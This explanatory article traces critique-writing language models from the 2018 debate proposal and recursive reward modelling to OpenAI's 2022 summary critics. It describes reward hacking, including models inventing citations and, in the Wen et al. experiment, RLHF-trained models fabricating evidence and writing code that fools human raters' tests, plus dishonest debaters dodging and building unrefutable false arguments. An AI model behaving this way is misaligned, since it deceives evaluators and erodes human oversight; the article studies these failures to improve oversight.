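# Critique-writing language models and their descent from AI safety via debate

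## Background: how ratings train a model, and why raters need help

A critique-writing language model, or critic, takes a question and an answer and writes out what is wrong with the answer. The critique is for whoever has to judge the answer, often a person whom an AI company pays to rate answers, and lately also a weaker model doing the same job. AI safety researchers took up the idea because they expected models to produce work that raters could no longer check without help. The idea grew out of debate, a 2018 proposal in which two models argue against each other before a human judge. The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 to find bugs in code.

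Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. Then they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to read the answers in that last step because the reward model replaces the raters, but its scores also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

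The reward model gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a number *r(x, y)*. In the usual formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and an answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Fitting works in the other direction, from raters' choices to scores. If raters pick one kind of answer in a share *p* of comparisons, its fitted lead is ln(p / (1 − p)).

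### How a missed flaw becomes a habit

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that an answer with invented citations can be distinguished from a properly sourced one only by checking. Checking is laborious, and rating pipelines skip it.

Suppose a model can either invent a citation or admit that it has none. Raters look up the citation in one comparison out of five and always reject the fake when they do. When they don't check, they prefer the answer with the citation 80% of the time because it looks better supported. The fake therefore wins 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.64 / 0.36), about 0.58.

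Training magnifies that lead. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the starting model's odds of one answer over another by e^(lead / β), which is a factor of about 315 for β = 0.1. A model that used to invent a citation in 5% of these answers would end up inventing one in about 94%, even though every rater who looked got it right.

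Now suppose a critic flags suspicious citations and raters look up three in five. The fake wins only 32% of comparisons, its lead falls to about −0.75, and the same training nearly eliminates the habit. The lead turns negative once raters check more than 37.5% of the citations. The figures are made up and real answers differ in more than one respect, but the example shows why modest help could matter. Raters only have to catch enough fakes to keep them from winning most comparisons.

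This failure is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

Developers now have other sources of reward. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. For work that no program can check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) as the two dominant kinds of feedback. A language model usually applies the rubric, so the reward depends heavily on how good that model is, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. People still provide ratings too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Replacing people with a model doesn't remove the problem.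 In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that reward rose while accuracy fell when a weaker model did the judging.

### An experiment on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the effect extends to real people. They distinguished between whether an output is correct, how people short of time judge it, and the automatic reward that training uses as a proxy for their judgment. A model that exploits this reward might still fail to fool people.

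One task was reading comprehension, using the QuALITY dataset. The model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for this and then trained it in separate runs against two reward models, one fitted to earlier human judgments of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. The other task was programming, using problems from the APPS benchmark and a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was close to what raters did in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

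In the evaluation, 35 people from the freelance site Upwork had three minutes per question and could read the passage as they worked. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
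|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any setting; for the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change as −1.8. With two options to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

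The raters tried at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests, but the output had changed. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued for only one side of the question, where the earlier version sometimes argued for both. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of them but failed the first test the rater tried.

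As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. Correctness went up, and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward had caused the misleading behavior.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the opening, which in roughly 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model can't learn to answer correctly without that information, so it can only learn to persuade. When they reran the general-reward setting with the full passage, a newer model and changed prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer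 fell as reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where they found milder truncation.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team replied that truncation is common in popular training software. They added that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point reasonably describes some rating work, but it does not justify the team's claim to have studied a standard RLHF pipeline, because a company would normally let the model read the text it is answering questions about.

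So the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It better supports a narrower claim, that people who have the passage and a reason to be right can become much worse at judging a model whose training rewarded persuasion. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept the general risk, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence of it. In that study, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language studied, including unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading.

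### Proposer, critic, judge

Scalable oversight covers methods that help a judge assess work too hard to assess alone. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is good. The proposer is the model that wrote the answer; some papers call it the generator, or Alice. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes down the flaws. One model can fill two of these roles, as when Kenton and colleagues used the same network as proposer and critic with different prompts.

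A discriminator, like a critic, reads the question and the answer, but it outputs only whether the answer is flawed. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to do both tasks in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A judge who is told only that an answer is flawed can accept or reject that verdict, whereas a critique gives the judge something to check. The argument for using critics assumes that this check is easier than judging the whole answer. Saunders and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one.

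Here is a small case, adapted from an example in McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. A user wants a function that opens a file only if it lies inside the directory `/safedir`:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

A function meant to open only files in `/safedir` opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`, so a rater who tries the obvious inputs will approve it. A critic points out that `/safedir_backup/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so it gets through. The rater can confirm this in a few seconds by comparing the two strings, without knowing anything about security or having to think of the odd directory name.

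The shortcut works because the complaint comes with an input that breaks the program. Many flaws can't be shown that way. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to explain, a case they did not investigate, and that raters may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims. Flaws in research design look harder still to judge. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models missed many of the flaws when they compared pairs of machine-learning proposals that differed by one planted flaw. Real proposals have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version to compare against. If the complaint is that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, the judge may need to understand the experiment about as well as the critic does. False complaints can also be hard to judge, since ruling out "this will fail under heavy load" can take more work than confirming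 a true bug.

### Precision and recall

A critic can fail by complaining about things that are fine or by missing things that are wrong. Two measures keep these failures apart:

- Precision = real flaws on the critic's list / all complaints on the list
- Recall = real flaws on the critic's list / all real flaws in the answer

The function above has two real flaws, the sibling directory and symbolic links, since a link inside `/safedir` can point to a file outside it. Suppose the critic reports the sibling directory and also warns that `/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets through. The second bug is plausible but hallucinated, because `abspath` turns that path into `/etc/passwd` before the check. Precision and recall are both 1/2. If the critic also reports the symbolic links and mistakenly complains that the function never closes the file (the user asked for an open one), recall rises to 2/2, but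 precision stays at 2/4 and the judge has two false alarms to rule out.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to report one that didn't exist. They did not know which balance between the two is best for training. Recall is also hard to measure outside an experiment, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in an ordinary answer.

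### Two uses of a critique

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, a 2026 paper on video captions, requires critiques to be accurate, complete and constructive. Accuracy corresponds to precision, and completeness to recall. A constructive critique explains how to fix the fault, which matters mainly when somebody will rewrite the answer.

People use critiques in two ways. One is to give the critique back to the proposer, which then writes a corrected answer. Saunders and colleagues call this conditional refinement, and McAleese and colleagues class it as self-correction. The critique succeeds if the answer improves, whether or not it convinces anyone. The other is to show the critique to a judge, where the goal is a more accurate verdict on the original answer. These uses can call for different critiques. "Use `os.path.commonpath` instead" may be all a proposer needs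 to repair the function, but a judge who has never heard of `commonpath` would be helped more by an example of a path that the function wrongly accepts. The discussion below covers critiques written for a judge, because the judge's verdict becomes the reward.

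## 2018: The debate proposal and the place of a single critique in it

The idea of showing a judge one model's objections to another model's answer comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed training models on a competitive game. They were worried about answers with flaws too subtle for the judge to spot. A second model could point out such a flaw, but its objection might also be wrong in a way the judge can't spot. The objection would then need a reply, and that reply would need checking. A debate lets this exchange continue until the judge knows enough to decide.

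### The game

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.

One debater wins exactly what the other loses. The judge might get the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In training, two copies of one network debate each other many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself, and the verdicts serve as the reward. People are too slow to judge every debate, so a reward model would judge most of them. Users of the finished model ask a question and get the answer from step 2, without needing to see a debate.

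The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that lies should lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They considered the claim an empirical one that might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

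The game differs from a courtroom or a debating club in two ways that matter for critics. Nobody assigns the sides, so a debater never has to defend an answer it believes to be false. A debater can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, so it can attack the weakest claim and ignore the rest, whereas a speaker in competitive debating is penalized for leaving points unanswered.

### Alaska or Bali

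Suppose a user asks where to go on vacation. Alice, who debates first, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Now Alaska looks better, until Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she resigns and Bali wins.

The judge could have felt sure after the second statement, and again after the third, while still missing a fact that the next statement supplied. The debate therefore ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, however confident the judge feels.

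Most relevant points never come up in the debate, such as the beaches in Bali or the option of Hawaii. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree if both debaters choose their moves well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up on whether people make good enough judges, adds another path. Alice says that Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that the user prefers too hot to too cold. Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob replies that it is January. A debater who foresaw both defeats would not have opened with Alaska. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii partway through, because that concedes that Alaska couldn't beat Bali.

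If the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, the debate can stop after Bob answers. Alice then loses unless she names the best destination, because Bob will name a better one. A judge working alone would need 999 comparisons to find the best of 1,000 destinations, but in this two-step debate one comparison is enough. A single objection can therefore do a lot if the judge can assess it. But an objection that looks sound may not be. When Bob answers "Bali" to Alice's "Alaska", the judge learns about the passport only if Alice gets to reply.

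### What each further step adds

To study the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. Alice tries to make H output 1, for yes, and Bob tries to make it output 0, for no. The number of statements they make determines which questions the game can settle.

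| Statements before the verdict | The answer to q is yes if... | Complexity class | The judge's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | Answer the question alone |
| 1 | there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Check an answer |
| 2 | there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | Check an answer after one objection |
| 3 | there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that H(q, x, y, z) = 1 | Σ₃P | Check an answer after an objection and a rebuttal |
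| Polynomially many | the pattern continues | PSPACE | Judge a full debate |

The problem of finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once and returns to its start illustrates NP. Finding such a route can take very long, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to NP because the model may produce answers that the rater could never have written, as long as the rater can recognize a good one.

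An answer with one critique corresponds to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂P. Suppose the question is whether some ten-line function correctly decides, for every path of up to 100 characters, whether the path lies inside `/safedir`. Alice writes a function x, Bob looks for a path y on which it fails, and the judge runs x on y. A judge who tries only a handful of paths can't tell a correct function from one that wrongly accepts `/safedir_backup`. With Bob's help, the judge needs to run only one path, because Bob will find a path on which x fails if one exists.

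A perfect critic thus replaces a vast number of tests with one, and the words "for every y" in the formula represent such a critic. An actual critic may overlook the failing path and let a wrong answer pass. For the formula to work, H must also be able to evaluate the critique without help. When a critique is hard to check, the judge needs a third step, the rebuttal. Saunders and colleagues tested the two-step game in 2022.

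Counting primes is an example of what longer debates can do. A computer can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but the best method that Irving and colleagues cited for counting all the primes up to 2ⁿ took roughly 2^(n/2) steps. In a debate, Alice states a total and then says how it divides between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and they continue until they reach a single number.

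The range from 1 to 16 contains six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice divides it | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Because the halves must add up to the total, if the total is false, at least one half must be false too. If Alice is honest, each half she states is correct, so Bob can't find an error. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so 64 splits are enough for the roughly 18 quintillion numbers up to 2⁶⁴. The judge only has to add and test whether one number is prime.

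If Bob had only one critique, he could say that the total should be 6, or that the mistake lies between 9 and 16. For a large range, the judge would have to do the counting to check his claim.

Bob also has to know which half is wrong at every split. If he knew only that seven was too many, he might challenge the range from 1 to 8, where Alice told the truth, and lose. The theory rules this out by assuming unlimited computing power.

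The same halving works for checking a long simulation, as long as each step is easy to verify and involves no randomness. More generally, Irving and colleagues showed that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is which side wins a version of Go with a turn limit if both sides play perfectly. Two debaters who disagree about the answer can play the game, and a novice can judge the debate by checking that the moves are legal and counting the score.

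Complexity theorists generally believe that each level of this hierarchy contains problems that the level below does not, but nobody has proved it. If P equals NP, every level with a fixed number of statements collapses into P, and polynomial-time algorithms could settle the same problems without a critique. Irving and colleagues also called these results only analogies, because they did not expect any trainable model to reach all of PSPACE. The results led them to hope that a weak judge need not limit how capable a well-supervised model can become.

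### What the argument assumes

The debaters need opposed rewards. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has an independent definition of honesty on which to base the reward. If both debaters could win, they might settle on the same consistent lies. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other can't refute. Using one network for both sides meets this requirement.

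The debaters also have to play close to optimally. The PSPACE result concerns perfect play, and Irving and colleagues admitted that they had no solid argument for honesty when play is merely good. They also knew of no theory showing that self-play reliably reaches near-optimal play. They worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

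The judge, H, has limited time but never makes a mistake, whereas people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that the judge rejects. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may correct judges' errors if their ability is above some threshold and amplify those errors if it is below. The article acknowledges that this is an intuition, and the threshold could differ from question to question.

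Irving and colleagues illustrated what debate demands of the judge with an example in which two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate narrows until only one inference is in dispute: if the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. But a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical, and Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy.

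A single critique depends even more on the judge than a long debate does. Further rounds of debate can break a dispute into smaller and smaller pieces, as in the prime example, but a judge with one critique has to decide the point as the critic put it.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, specified how a debate's accuracy depends on its length in a simplified model. The world is a long list of numbers, and the correct answer is a function of them. In each round, each debater reveals one number, and the judge updates perfectly on what it sees. If the answer depends on at most N of the numbers, N rounds are enough, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help. With fewer rounds, the error can be large. For example, if the question is whether ten hidden coin flips produced an odd number of heads, a judge who has seen nine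 of the coins can still only guess.

The debaters in this model never state anything false, since the judge could check and punish a lie. The honest debater can still lose because it has too little room to make its case. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) still considered it "a very open question" whether honesty wins with real judges and real questions. He pointed out that some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, for instance because the arguments for them have more parts.

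### An experiment with six pixels

The 2018 paper reports one formal experiment, on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. With 6 pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, both players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated higher. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With 4 pixels in total, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% on random pixels and 85.2% with debate.

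These gains are partly due to an easier task. The unaided judge had to choose from ten digits, while the judge of a debate chose between two. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge considered all ten and the dishonest player won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit. Accuracy in that version was 74.4% with 6 pixels and 59.7% with 4. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the dishonest player commit to one wrong digit in advance.

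The experiment involved no language or people. It also didn't test training, because a search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels. The dishonest player could reveal misleading pixels but not false ones, while a debater using words can make things up. The baseline was random pixels, which a single adviser who saw the image and chose the pixels might also have beaten, so the result doesn't show how much having an opponent helped.

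### The critic as a helper

The critics that companies later built have a second parent, in which the critic works for the judge and need not oppose the proposer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling. The authors, nearly all of them at DeepMind, started from the reward model of RLHF and asked how to apply it to work that people can't evaluate. Their answer was to train assistants for the evaluation itself:

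1. Train a model A₁ on a task that people can judge unaided, namely helping to evaluate the work of a more capable model A₂.
2. Train A₂ on feedback from people who have A₁'s help.
3. Repeat, with each model trained to help people evaluate the next.

Leike and colleagues imagined training a model to write fantasy novels. A user who had to read a whole novel for each rating would give very few ratings. An assistant could summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the assistant. For a model that writes research papers, the assistant would review each paper, checking whether the experiments were done correctly and the paper reports the results accurately.

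They also gave an assistant the job of a critic in the narrow sense. If the people dividing up an evaluation forget some aspect of the work, nothing constrains how the new model handles it. So one model could propose a list of things to check, and another could criticize the list for what it leaves out.

Leike and colleagues used the formula of the two-step debate in their own scheme. A₂ proposes x, A₁ responds with assistance y, and the user evaluates x with the help of y. The user also rates the assistance, and that rating is A₁'s reward, so its incentives differ from Bob's. When the answer is sound, Bob can win only by making it look unsound, while A₁ can report that it found nothing wrong and still earn a high rating.

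Bob looks for the most damaging objection because that is how he wins, which justifies the words "for every y". The helper's weakness is that it has reason to stop once the user is satisfied, so the formula fits recursive reward modelling only if users can tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Leike and colleagues left room for a mixture of the two approaches, since they allowed the models to be copies of one agent playing against each other.

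Their scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. They acknowledged that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it. They argued that evaluation is usually easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. They did not know whether errors would accumulate. A slightly unreliable A₁ might lead people to train a worse A₂, which would give worse help with A₃. If the errors stayed bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole chain was safe. Hubinger thought it just as uncertain whether this chain would produce a trustworthy model as whether honesty would win in debate.

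The two proposals are closely related. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification. In that scheme, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into parts that a model can answer, then trains the model on the result. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as an instance of the same scheme. A commenter on *New safety research agenda*, the forum announcement of their paper, remarked that Christiano had already suggested applying reward modelling recursively.

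### People in place of models

In 2018 no model could perform its role in either scheme in natural language. Irving and colleagues wrote that open-ended dialogue models were far from human performance and hard even to evaluate. An assistant that reviews papers would have needed a similar command of language, but the successes Leike and colleagues could cite for learned rewards came from Atari games, simple grid worlds and simulated motor control.

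Researchers could still test the judges by having people debate. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argued about whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won, but these were informal games. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* then called for proper experiments, with debaters who know more than the judge and questions whose answers the experimenters know.

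*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes such debates, which OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a tricky physics problem argued for different answers before a judge who didn't. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument.

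Barnes and colleagues responded by requiring each round to focus on one disputed claim from the round before, as in the prime-counting debate. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording by reinterpreting their earlier statements. To stop this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew where the argument would go. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only that far could stand in for the copy.

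In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that these rules did not solve. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so large that neither side could find the faulty step, even though both knew that the conclusion was false. To the judge, it looked much like an honest but complicated argument. The PSPACE result did not solve this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, an assumption that later debate theory has tried to weaken.

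## 2022: Models that critique summaries for human raters

By 2022 language models could write usable criticism, and OpenAI tried a much shorter exchange than the debates it had staged between people. A model answered a question and then criticized its own answer, and a person judged the answer with the critique at hand. The exchange included no reply to the critique. Saunders and colleagues trained the critic to imitate criticism that people had written. It was meant to help the judge, as in recursive reward modelling, and had no opponent and no reward for persuading the judge.

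### One model for six tasks

The base task was topic-based summarization, which means summarizing only what a text contains about one subject. OpenAI's raters, who were hourly contractors, wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose topics for which a keyword search wouldn't be enough. They usually added a topic that the text didn't cover, for which the correct summary is empty.

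One of the texts is a story about a quiet king who does jobs himself instead of giving orders. At the end the narrator thanks him, and he turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The question was about the story's setting. The team trained a single model to do six tasks with such a question:

| Task | What the model gets | Its output for the Minecraft story |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Text and question | The setting is a medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
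| Critiqueability | Text, question, answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | Text, question, answer | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Helpfulness | All of these and the critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
| Conditional refinement | All of these and the critique | The same answer, with the kingdom now located in Minecraft |
| Direct refinement | Text, question, answer, but no critique | The same answer, plus a last sentence about a video game |

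A rater preferred both rewrites to the original. But both still describe the king and the narrator, even though the question was only about the setting, and the critique doesn't mention this problem.

Most of these tasks require a model's output, so the team collected its data in rounds. First, raters wrote questions and summaries, and the team trained a model on them. Next, raters read that model's summaries, scored them from 1 to 7, described each flaw separately and rewrote the summary to fix it. A summary counted as critiqueable if the rater had described at least one flaw. Once the model could write critiques, raters read 8 to 16 of them per summary and marked the helpful ones. The final training set for topic-based summaries contained 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgments of critiques.

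All of the training was supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what the raters wrote. Saunders and colleagues thought a model trained this way was unlikely to raise an objection that no rater would have thought of. CriticGPT added RLHF two years later.

Using one network for every task was deliberate. It gives the critic the same knowledge as the proposer, so the critic should know about any mistake the proposer knows about. Irving and colleagues had wanted evenly matched debaters for a similar reason.

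### The assistance experiment

In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. The texts were longer than those in training, to give the critiques more room to help. Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote both an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters judged each kind of summary with and without the model's critiques, making six conditions. Six raters, all new to the text, took one condition each.

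Raters in the assisted conditions saw up to eight critiques, with duplicates removed. The model sorted them by its own estimates of their helpfulness, which the raters could see. Raters could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

Raters who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. They copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted raters found flaws, and edited only 15.3% of those they copied. They must therefore have written only about half as many themselves as unassisted raters did, so the model's suggestions partly replaced their own search.

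In model-written summaries, raters found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with the help of critiques and 54% without. With help, the average rating also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The increase in flaws found was largest for minor flaws and omissions, but raters also found more major flaws, critical flaws and factual errors. Help barely changed how long they took, apart from the time spent writing up the additional flaws.

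### Planted flaws

Raters could list more flaws because they accept false complaints. There was no way to check this with ordinary summaries, but the person who wrote each misleading summary had recorded its hidden flaw. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), gives the same percentages.

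The rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two thirds, although the paper's list of contributions gives it as 50%. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, so the true ratio of the two could easily lie between 1.3 and 2.1. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

In one case, the misleading summary said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offenses by judges and ministry staff, while the honest version said police and ministry staff. The rater working alone complained about two omissions but missed the error about judges. The rater with help copied a critique that objected to the mention of judges. The critique also wrongly denied that the ministry dealt with its own staff, but it identified the right sentence. In another case, a summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's duties omitted that one division has almost 50 duties. Neither rater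 noticed, and the one with help copied a critique about something else.

The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether the raters' complaints were valid. They accepted 71% of the complaints from raters with help and 73% from raters without, so precision hardly changed. Recall rose because raters made more complaints with help, which raised the number of valid ones from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid complaints also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

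A former colleague of the team called the test with misleading summaries the team's cleanest evaluation, in a forum commentary with nearly the same title as the announcement, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The former colleague expected critiques to help just as much with errors that models make naturally, but acknowledged this would be much harder to measure.

### Four critiques or eight

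In an earlier trial, the team varied the number of critiques that raters saw:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

Raters found 0.32 more flaws per summary with four critiques than with none, and going from four to eight still added another 0.25. Four critiques may also have saved raters some time, but the difference is about as large as its standard error. The paper reports no validity figures for this trial, so some of the additional flaws may not have been real.

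The model's critiques of a summary can also repeat one another. For a short summary about Noël Oakeshott's family, four of the eight critiques were requests for her children's names, worded slightly differently. A rater marked all four as helpful.

The team also tried highlighting quotes that supported each critique. This saved raters just under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting the longest run of words the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

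### Larger models and their own mistakes

Saunders and colleagues argued that a model can make a mistake and still identify it afterward because errors are easier to recognize than to avoid. They tested this by having five models of different capability critique their own summaries and asking raters to judge whether the critiques were helpful.

More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. The same critic also had more trouble with summaries from stronger models, even when raters had found a flaw in them. However, stronger models were also better critics, and their criticism improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticize, so a strong model's critiques of its own work were helpful more often than a weak model's. Scalable oversight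 depends on this pattern, because otherwise critiques would become less helpful as models became more capable.

The strongest critic was still helpful less often than a person. Saunders and colleagues also looked for the trend on four tasks where a program could check both the answers and the critiques, such as adding six-digit numbers and sorting words alphabetically. They found similar but less consistent results. They saw no strong reason to regard the trend as fundamental and didn't know whether it would hold if both the proposer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

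Later studies found that the trend continued for a while and then stopped. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain by checking their own answers and keeping the ones they judge best. The smallest models gained nothing, but with some checking methods the relative gain grew steadily with the computing power used to pretrain a model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. These models gained the most from judging answers from other model families.

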